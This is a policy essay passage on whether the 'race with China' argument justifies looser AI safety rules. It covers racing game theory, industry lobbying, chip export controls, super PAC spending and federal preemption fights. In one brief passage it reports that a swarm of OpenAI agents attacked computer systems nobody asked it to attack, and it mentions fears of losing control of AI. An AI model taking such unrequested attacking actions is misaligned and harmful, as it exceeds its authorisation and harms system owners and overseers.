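American officials have badly misjudged a rival's position before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence predicted hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States had been ahead all along. The Air Force and its suppliers stood to gain from the high estimates, and few people outside government could check them. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews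 critics who see the same habit of exaggeration in talk about Chinese AI.

Estimates of a rival's progress can also be too low. In September 1949, the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. AI is easier to check than missiles were, since anyone can try a released Chinese model. It is worth finding out who measured the gap and how, particularly when the person citing it stands to gain.

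The lead is hard to keep, whatever its exact size, for reasons that Abiri lists. The price of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched an OpenAI model with a training run that cost about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, although DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. Companies publish many models openly, researchers change jobs, and hackers steal secrets. All this happened while the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and nearly twelve times its private investment.

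Abiri concludes that a government that gives up safety rules for speed accepts a permanent risk in exchange for a few months' advantage. That is right if leading only means having better products for a while, because a country that falls three months behind can catch up by the same means its rival used. Sacks's worry makes more sense if the leader can at some point gain a lead that others can never close.

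*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a short lead might become decisive. Once AI systems can do most AI research, progress would no longer depend on a limited number of human experts, and the company with the best system would improve it fastest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive. If research ran ten times faster than it does today, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the present pace. The leader might use that lead to build weapons its rivals couldn't counter, or to stop their AI projects by force.

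Skeptics dispute each step. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could defeat every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal, and others expect spies to erase any advantage. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind an American breakthrough, and that unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States would lose its monopoly as it did with the bomb. But Ó hÉigeartaigh himself grants that it is "plausible" for AI to reach a stage where the leader can keep its lead indefinitely.

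A government that takes this possibility seriously should worry about rules that slow research itself, such as a pause or a cap on the computing power used in training, especially when AI is about to take over the research. The possibility is a poor reason to oppose a release review, which lets research continue. A safety rule also changes who reaches the critical point first only if it uses up the whole lead. If the United States is six months ahead and a rule delays its research by two weeks, it still gets there first.

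### What losing would cost

Suppose a rule raises the chance that China takes a lasting lead by two percentage points and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one point. Someone who thinks such a lead would be half as bad as a catastrophe should be indifferent to the rule. Someone who thinks it would be equally bad should oppose the rule, and someone who thinks it a tenth as bad should support the rule. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example shows how people who agree on them can still disagree about the rule.

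People who think a Chinese lead in AI would be a disaster worry about what an authoritarian government could do with the technology. It could watch everyone and put down opposition without needing large numbers of loyal police, and so might never fall. Aschenbrenner feared permanent totalitarian rule, and Rendall and colleagues call that fear reasonable even though they oppose racing. People who share the fear can also argue that safety depends on which country leads. Aschenbrenner wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the crucial moment and use the extra time for safety.

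That argument supports having a lead, but it also requires someone to use that lead for safety. A country that won't give up even a month of its lead never gets the safety the lead was supposed to provide. A rule that forces developers to pause and test is one way to use the time. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes a US government that cares about controlling superintelligence, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also put enormous power in the hands of would-be dictators at home.

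Some critics of racing see three dangers in it. The first is that the United States could lose. The second is war, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is already a likely place for a war to start. These critics don't treat war as certain, since leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction won't fight over it. The third danger is that people lose control of the AI, which becomes more likely when developers skip safety work to save time. If that happened, it would make little difference which country had been ahead.

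Abiri adds that speed does not keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. If capabilities spread within months, a model that helps people make biological weapons soon helps America's enemies too. This is a good argument especially for rules that require developers to protect their models from theft, which slow developers a little but help them keep their lead.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability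 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the team, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is one in *n* when there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, that is, when *se*/μ = 1/*n*. This gives

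*s* = μ/(*en*),

or total safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The formulas give these risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
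| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, danger rises with enmity between teams and, in most cases, with the number of teams. It falls when capability matters more than risk-taking (a higher μ). Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. According to the China argument, a rival is close and its success would be a disaster. Both beliefs make the teams in this model less careful.

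Armstrong and colleagues did not ask what happens when a law holds one team to total safety and leaves the other free, but the answer follows from their assumptions. With two teams, μ = 1, maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the free team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The regulated team wins a third of the races instead of half, but its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 25% to 33%, because its caution gives the rival less reason to take risks.

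This favorable result depends on the extreme assumption that a winner with no precautions always causes a disaster. If it did so one time in ten, the unregulated team would drop nearly all its precautions and win more than 99% of the races. The rule would then cut the chance of disaster only from 10% to about 9%, and the China argument would be right. The argument therefore depends heavily on how dangerous careless development is, and people disagree about that more than about anything to do with China. Sacks told Fox Business that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

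### When both sides would rather hold back

The China argument usually treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which American restraint would only help China. The two states in the last section faced the same kind of dilemma. Each scored 100 if both were strict and 60 if both were lax, but if only one was lax, it scored 130 and the other scored 40.

If racing alone is dangerous enough, a country that does it can expect 90 instead of 130. Being careful is then better if the other side is careful, by 100 to 90, but racing is still better if the other side races, by 60 to 40. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each country holds back if it trusts the other to do the same and races if it doesn't.

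Several 2026 papers examine how dangerous racing must be before mutual restraint can last. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop safely earn 59 each, while one who races against a safe player earns 121.6 if nothing goes wrong. Racing against a safe player stops being worthwhile when the chance of disaster passes about 52%, because a 48% chance of 121.6 is worth less than 59. Below that level only mutual racing is stable, above about 92% only mutual safety is, and in between either can last. These thresholds are high because the game gives a lone racer such a large payoff, but they suggest that self-interest alone may not produce restraint, since a government that put the risk at 10% would race with these payoffs.

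*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern with two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or a joint slowdown can last. Greater danger and faster progress in safety research both favor the slowdown. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews work of this kind, adds that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance of capabilities is safest, but the teams in their model make only one choice and can't bargain. Two governments that want to slow down together need a way to check each other's compliance, as American and Soviet missile negotiators did.

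If the situation is an assurance game, the outcome depends partly on what each country believes about the other. Rendall and colleagues think China is not clearly racing now but may feel it has to if Americans keep insisting that a race is on. The same talk weakens the Chinese officials and researchers who favor restraint. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published a plan whose first line declared a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said the line made it very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

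## Who uses the China argument, and what do they ask for?

American worries about losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, one official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

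Altman wanted money, but Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook wanted to avoid rules when he made a similar argument to the Senate in 2018. He was testifying after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. The contrast suggests that his view of China changed with Facebook's prospects there, although the government published its AI plan in between and he may have changed his mind.

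Companies that sell to the military used the China argument to ask for bigger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. It is hard to say how much the warnings helped, because the Pentagon already agreed with them. In 2019 the defense secretary cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

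The argument became nearly official doctrine in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI published its report. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Export controls cost American equipment makers sales, so not all of the commission's requests served industry. Jason Matheny, who worked on the commission, took the Chinese threat seriously without having an AI company to protect. He had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford, and he later helped to establish the chip export controls of October 2022.

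### What companies have asked for in China's name

By 2025 companies were citing China in support of almost any request. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House for its AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times by Transformer's count, and at least once under every proposal. OpenAI said that beating China called for faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by government agencies and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It also wanted relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with Washington, the only one of these four requests that concerns safety rules. Looser copyright law might speed up American AI, but it would also protect OpenAI from lawsuits by publishers, which would benefit the company even if China had no AI industry. The number of mentions is weaker evidence about OpenAI's sincerity, because the White House had announced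 that it wanted American dominance in AI, and anyone trying to influence the plan had reason to write in those terms.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, finds that companies and national security officials cite the race with China to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win state support for AI development.

In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race with China, and its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". When Senator Bernie Sanders discussed AI regulation on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists, Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Opponents of a rule can use the argument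 this way to discredit whoever proposes it without discussing whether the rule would slow AI development.

Investors have made the argument too. Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance, and his venture capital firm paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would help China. Leopold Aschenbrenner urged a trillion-dollar buildout of computing power and energy in a 2024 essay. Shortly afterwards, he started a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. He stands to profit if the country takes his advice, but he probably believes his forecast, since he has built his career on it.

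Much of this history comes from *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who doubts that China is racing, with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces the race story through testimony, essays, advertisements and policy submissions, and links each use to the policies the speakers wanted, from export controls to military partnerships to lighter regulation. This documentary method is good for establishing who said what and what they stood to gain, but it can't show how often companies got the same favors without mentioning China, or what officials would have done without the warnings.

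The researchers have connections of their own. Hashim edits Transformer. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), once gave OpenAI $30 million and paid for work at two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's China policy. Transformer discloses these connections, and its article still criticizes that policy.

### Tighter chip controls or looser ones

Anthropic and Nvidia both say the United States must stay ahead of China, but they draw opposite conclusions about selling it chips. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies have to lead in AI and that they owe their large advantage in computing power partly to export controls, so their main task is to avoid squandering it. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

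Anthropic and Nvidia mean different things by winning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. If that is the danger, every advanced chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory makes it worse. David Sacks, who sides with Nvidia on this, says that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and by that definition selling chips to China helps the United States win. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has dismissed the idea that AGI is near as a distraction. Someone who agrees with him has little reason to withhold chips from China for the sake of winning a race to AGI.

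When DeepSeek released its cheap model in January 2025, both camps said it supported their position. Sacks said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI safety. Amodei wrote, in an essay that ChinaTalk quotes, that it made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

Each company's position also suits its business. In *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), the Foreign Policy Research Institute compares the Chinese market's hold on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to that of Tolkien's One Ring. According to *But China?* (O'Byrne, 2026), data centers bring in about 90% of Nvidia's revenue, which reached $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese laboratories, so chip export controls hurt its rivals and cost it little.

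Nvidia has a serious argument for selling chips to China. O'Byrne explains that a generation of researchers learned to program on CUDA, Nvidia's software, so switching is slow and expensive for them. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to build a rival system. But those chips also let them train better models right away, and their dependence on CUDA helps the United States only if it is prepared to cut off their supply later.

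A person's view is easier to defend as sincere if they held it before they had a financial reason to. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which imposed the chip controls, and later joined Anthropic. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that the Chinese Communist Party "knows where it is behind" and was mobilizing vast resources to catch up. His Anthropic salary can't explain why he thought so in 2022. This test can't be applied to Nvidia, because its stated view of the national interest has matched its sales interest throughout.

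### The laboratories ask to slow down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI laboratories signed a public statement asking for slower development and binding rules. On September 8, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Within days, Amodei published an essay that agreed with part of this.

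Amodei had been moving in that direction for some months. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called transparency laws and chip controls "not enough". In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

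1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. If Sacks is right that America leads by six to nine months, the United States can't take a year alone without losing the lead, so the plan needs either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead, and Amodei asks for both. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the plan's third step as coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls. It also called a full stop undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian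 states to build AI first". Other companies use the China argument against safety rules, but Amodei uses it to argue for restricting chips so that the rules have time to work.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Huang did not. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice from the same week: "Run as fast as you can." Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, observed that the big laboratories rarely agreed on something so important and that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Sacks had already opposed pre-release approval.

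The disagreement fits the companies' interests fairly well. A chip maker sells more when its customers are racing, and investors with stakes in many AI companies have little to gain from a pause. Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Meta, Amazon, Palantir and Musk's xAI. But interests don't predict everything. Musk's company was behind the leaders, so one might have expected it either to want time to catch up or to object to any limit.

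OpenAI's position is harder to classify. By December it also wanted to pace development, as *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses. The Next Web reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30 that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Brockman is also a founder of the largest political fund opposing AI regulation. The two positions are compatible if he wants companies to set limits together but dislikes limits that governments impose.

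Some of Amodei's critics share his worry about safety but doubt his account of China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If an AI were so powerful that none of those things mattered, Bauschard asks, why should Americans expect to control it?

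### Do the laboratories want rules that shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics accuse leading AI companies of seeking it by asking for rules that they can afford to follow but newcomers can't. Amodei mentions in the September essay that Anthropic has faced this accusation for supporting regulation.

Karpf's version focuses on timing. Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company was winning. Anthropic had made a profit in two consecutive quarters, was preparing to go public, and was telling investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. Karpf wants someone outside the industry to set the rules.

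Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its form. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the next. A rule that halves everyone's speed keeps them in the same order, and the second developer needs a year to reach the leader's present position. If the rule instead sets a ceiling that no model may pass until its developer shows that its safeguards are adequate, the leader reaches the ceiling first and has to wait while the competitor closes the gap. Amodei's November proposals include both kinds, since they would limit how far AI may improve itself and also pace development in general. In his September essay, he openly promises that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is roughly what the critics object to.

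Amodei answers the charge partly by supporting exemptions for small companies. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for rules that spare companies not working at the frontier. This addresses the complaint about startups, but it does less for a company just behind the leaders, which would have to pay for the same audits and evaluators out of much smaller revenue.

His other answer is that Anthropic accepts burdens before anyone else has to. It took in outside evaluators while its rivals were free to refuse them, and Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. A company that only wanted to raise its rivals' costs would wait for a law that applied to them as well. But a handful of resident evaluators is a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size, and Amodei himself explains that a reputation for caution attracts recruits. The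 evidence is consistent with a sincere belief that also benefits Anthropic. A legislator can leave the question of sincerity open and ask whether the particular rule would also make sense if a competitor were ahead.

### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one for California. A network called Public First backed candidates who favored safety rules, and Anthropic, also an AI company, gave $20 million to a group within it.

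Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracks the spending through federal records, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent about $21.3 million of that, roughly two-fifths, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature and was running for Congress. He lost in June and said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

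Leading the Future then became cautious. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to closely contested general election races. The network had also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment.

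The AI industry did poorly in the November midterms. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. Both industries won all the races that were already safe, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

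White's breakdown for Fairshake, the main crypto fund, shows that an overall success rate means little. The fund advertised 86 winners in 93 races, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks these funds get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and a fund that keeps losing close races is less frightening. Still, we can't infer from these defeats what voters thought about China, because candidates lose for many reasons. A bad year for Republicans, for example, would also have hurt those with AI money.

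### Does the argument persuade voters?

Washington is receptive to the China argument. Munis (2026) reported in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* that China was the common ground between technology executives and lawmakers at the Hill and Valley Forum in March 2026, where the Speaker of the House gave the keynote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

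Voters seem harder to convince. In a poll that TIME published in July 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors more caution, asked Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant withholding tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, and moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. In another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead, through safety restrictions and strict testing, to stop any country from building a very powerful system, while 23% wanted to build one as fast as possible to outpace China.

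The survey's wording favored caution because it mentioned terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent who feared China could choose caution for that reason. The same institute would probably have found less support for caution if it had described the careful approach as letting China catch up.

In spring 2025, Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America against China. In it, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Given that aim, the group had no reason to tilt the question toward caution. But neither option mentioned China, so the answers show what people want before they hear the China argument. Testing whether the argument would change their minds would take an experiment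 in which a random half of respondents heard it before everyone answered the same question.

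## Has the China argument changed federal policy in Washington?

Congress has twice declined to ban state AI laws, although supporters of a ban said it would help the United States beat China. The first attempt was a ten-year ban in President Trump's tax and spending package, which the House passed by a single vote in May 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

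The ban came closer to passing than that vote suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the ban's leading Senate supporter, but then abandoned the deal and forced the vote. By then the ban was sure to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Blackburn did not object to preemption itself. Biometric Update reports in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* that in March 2026 she released a draft federal law that would override at least some state AI laws. By contrast, Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the 2025 ban would have replaced all state laws aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing".

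Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again that autumn by seeking to add the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes every year and which often carries measures that would struggle alone. Technology companies and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, backed the attempt. On December 2 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, calling the measure "controversial" and describing the two sides as "kind of dug in". The White House and much of the Republican leadership wanted preemption but could not find the votes.

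### Why Republicans split

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders in June 2025 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws. Ron DeSantis of Florida later called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies. Republican states had their own AI laws to defend, such as Tennessee's 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Laws like this do not delay frontier models, so the China argument gave governors no reason to give them up. Because the ban also threatened these laws, along with state rules on deepfakes and children's safety, it drew many more opponents than a ban on frontier safety laws alone would have.

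Populists on the right distrust the AI companies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many Republican voters worry about jobs, schools and children's mental health, and that some religious Christians regard AI as a false god. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled Republican voters that month and found that 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The figures Kahn gives don't show how many would still want this if it meant losing ground to China, but they help explain why a Republican politician could vote against the industry without much fear of Republican voters.

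### Preemption by executive order

On December 11, 2025, nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed an order that tried to do some of what Congress wouldn't. He declared that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win it. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) contains three complaints about state laws. The first, that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, is relevant to the race. The other two, that states force "ideological bias" into models and that they regulate beyond their own borders, don't depend on competition with China.

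A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but exempt those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. The exception for child safety met one of the governors' main objections. The threat to broadband money probably undercut that concession, since rural states, many of them Republican, need the money most.

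By June 2026 the campaign had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had opposed a related effort by the Federal Communications Commission. California's frontier safety law stayed in force, and by July New York and Illinois had enacted similar laws. The order may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from pursuing similar laws, because a state that fears losing its grants can drop a bill without anyone suing, though this effect is very hard to observe.

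In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its AI legislative framework, which asked lawmakers to preempt state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency. The technology industry praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could doom it.

### The order Trump didn't sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company limited who could use it. Officials who had spent a year dismissing the risks of AI began to discuss reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested an FDA-style licensing system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".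 The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who would test the models.

After weeks of negotiation, officials settled on a voluntary review. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer could then give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. These partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before its public release. A developer that used all 90 days would therefore have waited longer than that to reach the public.

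The rest of the draft mostly concerned the government's own computer networks. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text, including a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favored the voluntary system, according to Kahn.

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to an executive order signing the next afternoon. Sacks had left his government post in March but still attended briefings on the order. He had reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it, but then he changed his mind. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The White House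 called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government and that any federal review could slow them down and give China an edge. He also feared that a later administration would make the review compulsory. Trump gave reporters a similar explanation, saying "we're leading China, we're leading everybody, and I don't want to do anything" to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) includes a longer transcript, in which he went straight on to say that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and that the order "could have been a blocker". He had combined the China argument with the worry about investment and jobs that gives exit threats their force.

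Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call the draft about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be, but they take the objections to it seriously. A laboratory that joins the review releases its models later than one that doesn't, and they cite a policy analyst, Neil Chilson, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. Government testers might have had to review all six at once. The ban on licensing also offered less protection than it appeared to, since any later president could replace the order with a stricter one. Sacks's fear about the future was therefore reasonable, but it would apply to any federal review, however short or voluntary.

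### Two texts, twelve days apart

Trump signed an order with the same title on June 2, this time in private. Most of the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), matches the leaked draft word for word.

| Provision | Draft leaked in May | Order signed June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason for the US lead | Talent, and a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation" | Same |
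| Defense of federal networks | New measures within 30 days | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury forms it with industry, within 30 days | Same |
| Which models the review covers | NSA director decides, after classified tests | Same |
| Government access before trusted partners | Voluntary, up to 90 days | Voluntary, up to 30 days |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
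| Commerce Department's part in the design | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute directly | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the institute's head |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
| Criminal law | Priority for cases of AI-assisted hacking | Same |

The two real changes are the shorter window and the larger role for the Commerce Secretary. The larger role looks like a small victory for Commerce in its dispute with the intelligence agencies and has no obvious connection to China.

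The shorter window fits the China argument, which is about speed, and it saved a participating developer up to two months. But some industry officials had been pushing for a 14-day window, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Ordinary bargaining between 90 days and 14 could have produced 30 without any late-night calls. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks had perhaps "won the battle" by delaying the order but had "lost the war" when Trump signed nearly the same document.

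Reporters heard several other explanations for the cancellation. A government official suggested "egos in general". Some of Nextgov's sources said the problem was that several chief executives couldn't come. If that had been the whole problem, Trump could have signed the original text on another day. An industry source told Axios that people were asking why the Treasury, which has little expertise in software security, would lead the clearinghouse. The Treasury still leads it in the signed June text, so that objection can't have had much influence.

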